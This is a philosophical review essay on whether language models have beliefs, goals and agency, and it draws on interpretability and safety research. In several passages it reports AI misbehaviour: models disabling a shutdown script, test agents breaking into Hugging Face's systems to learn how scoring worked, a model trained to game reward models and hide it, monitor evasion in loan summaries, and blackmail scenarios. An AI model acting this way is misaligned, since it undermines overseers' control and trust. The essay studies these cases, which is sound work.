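Keith Frankish accepts Dennett's approach but still reaches a deflating conclusion. In *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024), he describes asking ChatGPT where Balzac got married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that Sally, who wants to see where her favourite author Balzac married, should go there. Frankish doubts that anyone could have predicted these answers without attributing to it the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By this standard,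 ChatGPT has millions of beliefs.

Frankish calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because he attributes only one desire to them. He follows Dennett's method, which is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People talk to one another because they depend on one another, but Frankish sees no need that a chatbot could meet by informing or advising anyone. The one desire he attributes to it is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to produce a reply that is cooperative by human standards. A chess computer similarly wants to play chess, not to pass the time or enjoy a victory.

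Frankish doesn't say the same of people, because a person's talk fits into much other behaviour, and we can't explain it all by supposing that she only wants to chat. For example, someone who says she is worried about a leak also puts a bucket under it.

This reply is sensible, but it makes his conclusion depend on the chatbot being able to do little besides talk. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, write programs across several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. If such a system wanted only to produce a cooperative-looking reply, it could write that the tests had passed. When it keeps editing the program until they pass, we predict its behavior better by supposing that it wants them to pass. Frankish's single desire fits the chatbot he questioned better than it fits these agents.

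Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the coding agents settle the matter. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Training may also have left them with a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour.

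They suggest two answers to this worry. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. The second suggestion needs care, because almost any behaviour fits a wish to please if we decide afterwards what the system thought would please. It is better to measure how stable the behaviour is.

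### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

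They then looked for a score, or utility, for each outcome that would account for the choices. They supposed that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such scores fit the answers, the more coherent the preferences.

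Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice across three pairs are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce one a quarter of the time. The rate fell as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models, including some alarming ones that put the model's own existence above human well-being.

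The low rate of cycles suggests that the models weren't answering at random, but coherent answers needn't express goals. If we asked a model which of two animals is heavier, its answers would also form a consistent ranking, and nobody would infer that it wanted animals to be heavy. A ranking becomes evidence of a goal when the system acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher. These experiments mainly recorded what models said they preferred, and a chatbot has little opportunity to act on such preferences.

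The results also depend on how the questions are asked. If a model always answers "A" and each pair of options is shown in both orders, it chooses each outcome half the time and looks indifferent. Combining the two orders is a reasonable way to find any remaining preference, but it hides how much the answers depended on the layout. Every question also required a choice, so a model could not say that it was indifferent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings from Mazeika's study did not replicate once models had that option.

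### Answers that change with the format

Khan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models hold the values of any particular culture. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with words, neither of which should matter. They set the temperature to zero so that random sampling wouldn't change the answers.

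All five models changed many of their answers. The team compared these changes with the typical difference between the average answers of people in 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. (With four options, neighbouring answers are about 0.33 apart.) Changing the format often had a larger effect than this. So researchers who asked the questions in different formats might conclude that the same model has the values of different countries.

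This is good evidence against inferring a model's values from a single questionnaire. But it doesn't compare models' consistency with people's, because the benchmark was how much countries differ, not how much people change their answers when someone reverses the options. Order can affect people too, as when Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers strongly favoured whichever stockings were on the right. People tend to be least consistent about things they have no view on, and the same may be true of models. We would learn more from choices that have consequences.

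### Trying as hard as one can

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities toward a goal it has been given. A model that does poorly on a task may not be pursuing the goal, or may not be able to reach it. To distinguish the two, they tested each ability the task requires separately, then measured how far the model used those abilities when it had to combine them.

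A model might be asked to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. In a separate test, it measures each block several times and takes the average, which works well. With these abilities it could build a tower of 90 centimetres, while picking blocks at random would give 50. If it measures each block only once and builds a tower of 70, it has made half of the possible improvement over random picking. A lack of measuring ability doesn't explain the shortfall, because the separate test showed that the model can measure better.

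Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, which required gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out plans. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, but neither are people, who also skip checks they know they should make. The result shows that pursuing a goal is different from being good at a task, and that we can measure the first without simply measuring the second.

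In a later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers first checked what an agent could do and then altered its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, much as rotating a maze would, and with tasks in which it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. But goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task could influence its behaviour. Its success across these changes is what we would expect of an agent pursuing a goal, since a memorised routine would tend to fail when the surroundings change. The effect of irrelevant cues suggests that it pursued the goal imperfectly, though people pursuing a goal can also be distracted.

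In both studies, the researchers gave the model a goal. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model pursues what someone has asked for, but they don't show whether it has goals that nobody gave it.

### Models that seemed to resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to keep existing.

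Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models interfered simply because they had been told to finish the problems and it wasn't clear whether this mattered more than letting the computer shut down. When they rewrote the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unsolved, the models they tested stopped interfering.

The retest counts against self-preservation, because a strong desire to survive should not have disappeared when the instruction was made clearer. But it doesn't count against agency. A system that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths, then allows it on learning that shutdown takes priority, is behaving much as an agent with an ordinary goal would. The retest also didn't settle the matter for every model, as Palisade later reported that some still interfered with shutdown when their instructions told them not to.

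*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem with deception. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then starts to play once outside. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether it changes tactics when the owner is plainly sceptical. The paper gives a similar example of a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to get round the monitor or had acquired a reflex for writing harshly about certain people.

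Smith and colleagues add two complications that seldom arise with animals. A model that deceives someone in a made-up scenario may be playing a part it thinks the user asked for. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be sincere.

### A lesson from chimpanzees

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers who look for scheming in AI (the covert pursuit of goals nobody intended) risk repeating the mistakes of those who tried to teach apes language in the 1970s. The earlier researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to their animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

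The best-known anecdote is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". She may have coined a name for the swan, or she may have signed separately about the water and the bird. When Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teacher had just made. "Marion Starlight" is a better example of naming than "water bird", because the model later used the name in a connected account of one person's life. But it too is a single striking case, and the researchers had asked for a name.

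There are two good replies to the comparison. First, it is much easier to run controls on a model than on a chimpanzee. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can put a model into closely related situations, change what it has reason to believe and see how its actions change, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. Nobody could repeat Washoe's encounter with the swan a thousand times with one detail changed. Second, overlooking a dangerous goal in a powerful AI system could do great harm, whereas crediting a chimpanzee with too much grammar did little. This is a good reason to investigate an alarming anecdote, but it doesn't make the anecdote better evidence.

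### Agents that attacked a company during a test

By 2026, the behaviour that needed explaining was also occurring outside invented scenarios. In July, while taking a cybersecurity test, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an investigation published in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

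METR had records of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked and of the messages they sent to one another. Such records can be better evidence of motive than the break-in alone, because agents with different aims could carry out the same break-in but would probably plan it differently and use the results differently. An agent that wants the answers would probably look for them, use any it finds and tell the others where they are. An agent that wants to understand the scoring would probably look for the scoring program and tell the others what it learns about it.

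It is uncertain how far we can trust what the agents wrote. Written reasoning may leave out what caused the behaviour, as the shoppers' explanations did. The messages are also not independent of one another. An agent that reads another's plan may repeat its stated purpose, so hundreds of agents could profess an aim that only a few started with. Understanding the scoring may also have been only a means to a higher score, in which case the agents were still pursuing the test's goal, but in a way nobody had authorised. One could test METR's reading by rerunning the exercise in a sealed copy of the environment and telling the agents at the outset how the scoring works. If curiosity about the scoring drove the attack, most of them should then leave the company alone.

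## What researchers find inside AI systems

Rerunning the Hugging Face test would only give researchers more behaviour to interpret, but they can also look inside the system. A neural network runs on a computer, so researchers can read every number it computes and change any of them partway through, which neuroscientists can't do with a monkey. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input, unlike the network's parameters. It is harder to work out what the activations represent and to decide which findings would justify saying that the system pursues a goal.

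### Searching through options

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible options and rates them against an objective. Training meets this condition because it searches for parameters that reduce the network's errors, but the resulting network may not. For example, a network that labels photographs makes few errors because training found good parameters for it, but it generally doesn't search for anything when it labels one. Hubinger's team calls the training process the base optimiser, and a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimiser. The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimiser might search for something other than what its training rewarded.

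A system can pursue a goal without searching in this sense. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for a moment, then tumbles into a random new direction. It tumbles less often while food is becoming more concentrated, so on the whole it moves towards food. It never compares two directions and picks one, because the searching was done by evolution. A satnav does search, comparing many routes and picking the fastest, but it has no interest in where the driver is going. Hubinger's criterion would therefore make a poor definition of agency, but it is useful for assessing the absent-chooser argument, because coming up with options, rating them and acting on the best is much of what we ordinarily mean by choosing.

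### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's designers gave it no component for predicting what a move will do, yet it plays very well, and even better with extra time to compute before moving. It may be planning or relying on a large collection of good habits.

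Bush's team guessed that a network that planned would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Every square has 32 activations in each of the network's three layers. The team read these with linear probes. For each of the five values, a probe multiplies a square's 32 activations in one layer by a separate set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. It then predicts the value with the highest score. A probe has only 160 weights, so it could hardly solve the puzzle by itself.

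The probes predicted later moves far better than similar probes that received only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in some examples the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the team made the player stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate during those steps.

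The recordings from monkeys' parietal cortex showed that activity can match a choice closely without producing it, so Bush's team edited the network's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team made edits of a similar size using probes with random weights. They tried 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

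| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plan is a difference-making cause in List's sense. When the team replaced the plan to take the short route, the network usually stopped taking that route, and the new plan usually worked across many levels. The evidence is weaker for boxes, especially in the first layer, where more than 40% of edits failed. Random edits also sent the player the long way about 30% of the time, so some of the effect may come from merely disturbing the network.

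The network's plan is a pattern across the whole board, in all three layers. Bush and colleagues describe no separate part that inspects finished plans and picks one. Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser depends on whether it evaluates plans as well as forming them, and the direct evidence that it does is a set of suggestive examples. The researchers also found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether networks can learn to plan in general.

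### Rhymes that come before the line

Language models output one token at a time, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often works out possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They traced how these features affect one another, then strengthened or weakened them in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

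In one test, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line comparing the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and the "rabbit" features helped produce the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. A poem about rain, for example, ended by describing the world as "wet and green".

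Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their tools give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

Planting a word shows that such a state can direct the line, but not that the model normally relies on one. Similarly, a driver who changes route because a passenger tells her to may have been driving out of habit until then. But in the rabbit example, the team also suppressed the existing plan and the line changed, so the planned word does seem to be a difference-making cause.

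Language models seem to plan in some cases, but it is less clear how common this is. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could identify the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. Under the strict test in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a model plans only if the same representation causes both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as when a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a". With rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

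### A shared workspace

A planned rhyme might affect only the circuits that write verse. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in language models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

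They started with information that a model is in a position to put into words. Let h be the model's list of activations for one token at one layer. They calculated how much a tiny change in h would change the model's final activations, for that token and the ones after it, and averaged the result over a thousand varied texts:

J = average of (change in final activations / change in h).

J is a grid of numbers that relates each activation in h to each final activation. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Gurnee's team calls this method the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call such a grid a Jacobian.

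Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, "spider" scores highly on the lens, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the part of the activations that corresponds to "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that required an unspoken step like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

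A single replacement can also change the answers to different questions. When the team replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. This kind of edit worked in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. These rates are modest, but a state that affects many different answers is much closer to a belief than any entry in Block's lookup table.

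The workspace holds only a small part of what the model represents. About 25 of the lens's word-like components are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. But they strongly affect what the model can report. The team asked models to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The team split the representation of each item into the part inside the workspace and the much larger part outside it. When they replaced the part inside the workspace with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the part outside the workspace had this effect in only 5 per cent.

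Much of what a model does bypasses the workspace. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

### Why a workspace is not a chooser

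The workspace is a promising place to look for a choice between options. In one experiment, the team gave the model a list of its past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the latest result had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. "Repeat" scored highly on the lens after the happy result and "switch" after the sad one, though both prompts mentioned both strategies. When the team swapped these workspace contents between the two prompts, the model's choice flipped in both.

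The strategy in the workspace was therefore a difference-making cause of the choice. But the workspace may only have carried the decision, as a noticeboard can carry one that everyone in an office acts on. Something has already favoured "switch" over "repeat" by the time "switch" appears, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the workspace. The workspace is also a format for information rather than a separate component, and the model uses it from about a third of the way through its layers until shortly before the end. It doesn't seem to need a self in charge of it, because a base model has it before post-training adds an assistant's point of view.

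The contents of the workspace don't always determine what the model says. The team identified which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then wrote the opening of its reply to choose the other one. Immediately after that opening, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly on the lens. The model still went on to argue for the outcome it had earlier rejected in 88 per cent of cases.

The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. Researchers think the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back to earlier areas, and a single forward pass has no such loops. The lens identifies only concepts with single-token names and lists them without showing how they fit together, so it might not distinguish a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a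 conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing while they discussed it with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, so it would help if other groups repeated them on other models.

### Whether a model knows what it meant

If a model can have a word in mind before writing it, it might be able to tell whether it meant to write it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting words into a model's replies. In one example, he wrote "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. Lindsey repeated the exchange but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as its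 own.

The model saw the same text both times, so the difference in its answers can't have come from the text. Its answer depended on its earlier activity, whereas people who defend a photograph they rejected seem to rely on what is in front of them. But its second answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had written the word. Wegner misled people in a similar way with well-timed words.

This ability is unreliable. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest signs of it, and other models showed weaker ones. In a related test, Lindsey told models that he might plant a thought in their activity and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time, even at the layer and strength that worked best. They also added details they may have invented, such as that the thought felt too intense. Lindsey says that models still usually fail to introspect.

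Gurnee's team found part of the mechanism in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one version of the planted-thought test, the team began the model's reply with a claim to have noticed something. The model then named the planted concept up to 54 per cent of the time. When the team disabled the 1 per cent of heads that best relay the contents of the workspace, the rate fell to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce the rate.

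However, a model can't report an intention it never had. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model's internal state was the same too. When Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten. The models can't have been recalling different secret choices, so they picked an option only when they answered.

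The models could keep to a secret choice when the text contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When Shkolnikov let a model draw an option at random and then added it to the text, the model's later answers followed it about 99 per cent of the time, and so did its explanations. A model may therefore produce a fluent explanation of a choice entirely after the choice was made.

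### Explanations that differ from the computation

Models also misdescribe how they reach answers. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced how it got 95. One group of features computed a rough sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. But when the team asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

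In other cases, a model writes reasoning to justify an answer that something else caused. *What's the Plan?* cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote justifications for them. The model must already have favoured the suggested answer when it began to write, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had already picked the stockings when they praised the quality.

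A model's written reasoning can also contribute to its answer. When Gurnee's team suppressed the workspace in Sonnet 4.5, the model's performance on math problems fell much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. This is probably because the written steps can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the workspace. So we can't dismiss written reasoning, but we have to check whether the answer depends on it.

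### What inspection can establish that behaviour cannot

Two systems can behave identically for different reasons, and sometimes we can tell them apart only by changing something inside. Gurnee's team put Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens as the model read the prompt. When the team removed these and similar representations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising a test.

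Inspection could also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that we can't tell what someone wants from behaviour alone. Suppose the man who always misses his train were a machine, and we could find the state that represents his estimate of how long the walk to the station takes. If we corrected it and he began to catch the train, we would have good reason to think he had wanted to catch it all along. If he followed a fixed rule, he might have no such state to correct. This test also needs assumptions, because activations are unlabelled and we could mistake some other state for his estimate.

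These findings also bear on the second premise of the absent-chooser argument, that a language model contains only a computation that yields probabilities, followed by a random draw. The premise is still true, but the computation can include a planned rhyme or a strategy of switching, and changing either can change what the model does. The premise alone therefore doesn't show that nothing in the model chooses. A sceptic also has to explain why states like these fall short of choosing. Researchers haven't found a separate component that does the choosing, but their tools miss too much to rule one out.

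Finding a goal inside a model wouldn't convince everyone that the model is an agent. Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and argues that no experiment on deceptive behaviour has established this, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied the objective. Inspection can help distinguish these two sources, since an objective learned in training can persist when the prompt doesn't supply it. Gurnee's team examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on the lens at the start of its replies even to unrelated questions, such as a simple multiplication, and never appeared in a similar model without this training. The objective came from outside, but the model seemed to carry it from one conversation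 to the next. Testing whether it drove the replies would require removing it and checking whether they changed.

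## Which part of an AI system would be the agent

If a model carries an objective from one conversation to the next, the objective presumably belongs to something that outlasts a conversation. A planned rhyme lasts only a few words. So anyone who calls an AI system an agent has to say which thing they mean, and there are at least four candidates:

- **The weights**, another name for the network's parameters, which every conversation shares.
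- **One running conversation**, meaning the model as it processes a single exchange.
- **The persona**, a character with traits and goals that the model represents and whose words it produces.
- **The whole system**, including the harness, any saved memory and the tools.

Suppose Maria has two chats open with the same assistant and asks in both whether to leave her job. In the first she has mostly talked about her mortgage, and the assistant advises her to stay. The second began the same way but has gone on for hours, and the replies now come from a mystical character called Aura, who tells her to leave. Both chats use the same weights and the same memory file.

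| What we count as the agent | Number of agents | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | Both to stay and to leave |
| A running conversation | 2 | One says stay, the other says leave |
| A persona, wherever it appears | 2 | The Assistant says stay, Aura says leave |
| A persona within one conversation | 3 | As above, but the Assistant in the second chat is a separate agent that gave no advice |
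| The whole system | 1 | Both to stay and to leave |

If Maria's neighbour opened a chat with the ordinary assistant from his own account, there would still be one set of weights and two personas, but there would now be three conversations, four personas-within-a-conversation and two whole systems. How we count agents affects what we should say about the advice, because a single agent that told Maria both things has contradicted itself, whereas two agents have only disagreed, as two doctors might.

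### Weights, conversations and threads

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we are talking to something close to the running conversation. He avoids the dispute about whether chatbots have real beliefs by introducing quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that these states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon objects that they don't explain how a language model differs from a chatbot of the 1960s. That is fair, but we can still use them to count the candidates for the agent without first settling which ones have minds.

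*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the weights as the agent. The weights define an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The third reason is the strongest. Maria's two chats alone wouldn't establish it, because a good doctor also gives opposite advice to different patients. But the same weights can produce a careful doctor's words in one chat and a villain's in another, and no single set of goals predicts both.

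The hardware is no better a candidate for the agent, because one server in New York may process Maria's first message and another in Texas her second, while a single chip works on many people's conversations at once. The agent could instead be the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever that happens. But some companies switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of such runs in which each continues the conversation from the one before.

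The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of a conversation are too weakly connected for anything to persist through it, because each forward pass inherits only the transcript and the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also uses what it computed for earlier tokens, through its attention heads. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than today's largest models, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads in each of 80 layers, to 100 earlier tokens). Each link carries 128 numbers, and some of these numbers can encode a rhyme the model has planned.

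Their answer also counts against identifying the agent with a thread. If a company switched models partway through the line about the starving rabbit, after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive the words but not the plan to end on "rabbit". It would process the transcript afresh and might aim for "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. They don't think moving the same model to another server has this effect, because the model usually recomputes nearly the same numbers from the transcript.

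Congdon goes further and suggests that one could alternate between two models at every token and still get a coherent reply, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, coherent text is poor evidence that one agent produced it, because the plans behind the text would belong to different models.

### Characters and whoever plays them

Neither weights nor conversations explain why Maria's second chat changed so much halfway through. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. A language model can continue a physician's speech or a conspiracy theorist's, and the helpful assistant is another role it can play. This fits Shkolnikov's finding that models told to choose an option in secret hadn't chosen one, since any of the ten options would have suited the role. But an actor has a life offstage and reasons for taking the job. It isn't obvious that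 anything in a language model does, so talk of role play leaves open whether there is a player with its own aims in addition to the character's. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), Shanahan asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of consciousness in systems that seem to be "mere" simulacra.

*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of what it means for a model to take on a persona. Realists hold that the model really has the persona's beliefs and desires. Simulationists hold that the model simulates the persona, and fictionalists hold that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism, partly on the grounds that realists can't explain how training would produce such mental states.

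A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, objects that a chatbot, unlike Frodo, responds to what we type. It borrows an example from Chalmers, the shopping cart on a retailer's website. The cart runs on many machines around the world and isn't a physical object, but it isn't fictional either, because you can put a kettle in it and buy the kettle. The post calls chatbots virtual entities of this kind. A fictionalist can reply that people also write to soap-opera characters and get answers from the scriptwriters. This reply works only if the chatbot character's supposed wishes have no effect of their own, and there is some evidence that they have one.

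Gilg and colleagues, whose results Beckmann and Butlin describe, found a pattern of activations that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model answered as its usual assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it was strong for phishing when the model answered as an "evil" persona. So what the model favours seems to depend on the persona.

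Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on an open model, Qwen 3 32B, after a conversation in which it had come to talk like Aura. Chalmers uses this name for the characters described to him by people who are convinced that their chatbot has become conscious. Beckmann and Butlin kept the transcript the same and changed only the numbers stored for the assistant's earlier words, moving them towards the usual assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered model always called itself a language model. This preliminary result suggests that a persona is partly a state that the model carries forward and that affects what it writes.

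This doesn't settle whether Aura is a new agent or the old one with a changed personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod passed through his brain in 1848, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". We still think he was the same man before and after the accident. Aura similarly has access to everything the model computed earlier in the conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real objection to treating her as a separate individual. They still consider both the personas and the running conversation serious candidates for the agent.

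Asking an AI system who it is won't settle which part of it is the agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments prompted by an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Some replies identified the speaker as Paul, running on Opus, while others identified it as Claude, with "Paul" as the bot's name.

### Where the aims might be

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) ask which of these things is the "locus of agency". They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about what one prefers. Their model draws on earlier work, including Shanahan's. In it, a network learns to represent many characters during pretraining, because a story about a man who wants his friend's job is easier to continue if the network represents what he wants. Post-training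 then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves.

Researchers trained a model to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for, and it began to express a wish to harm people when asked about other things. We would expect this if training shifts the model towards the sort of character who would write such code, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then only doing what it was asked.

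It is less clear whether the Assistant is the only thing with aims. On one extreme view, the network has aims, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant to further them. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system. It has no aims of its own, and any aims are the Assistant's.

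On a third view, a simple mechanism selects among personas, and the selection itself serves an aim. *The Persona Selection Model* gives the example of an assistant that a company has trained to keep people chatting. The network might learn to do three things:

1. Keep a stock of personas with different personalities and interests.
2. Keep estimating how likely it is that the user is getting bored.
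3. Switch to another persona when that probability gets high enough.

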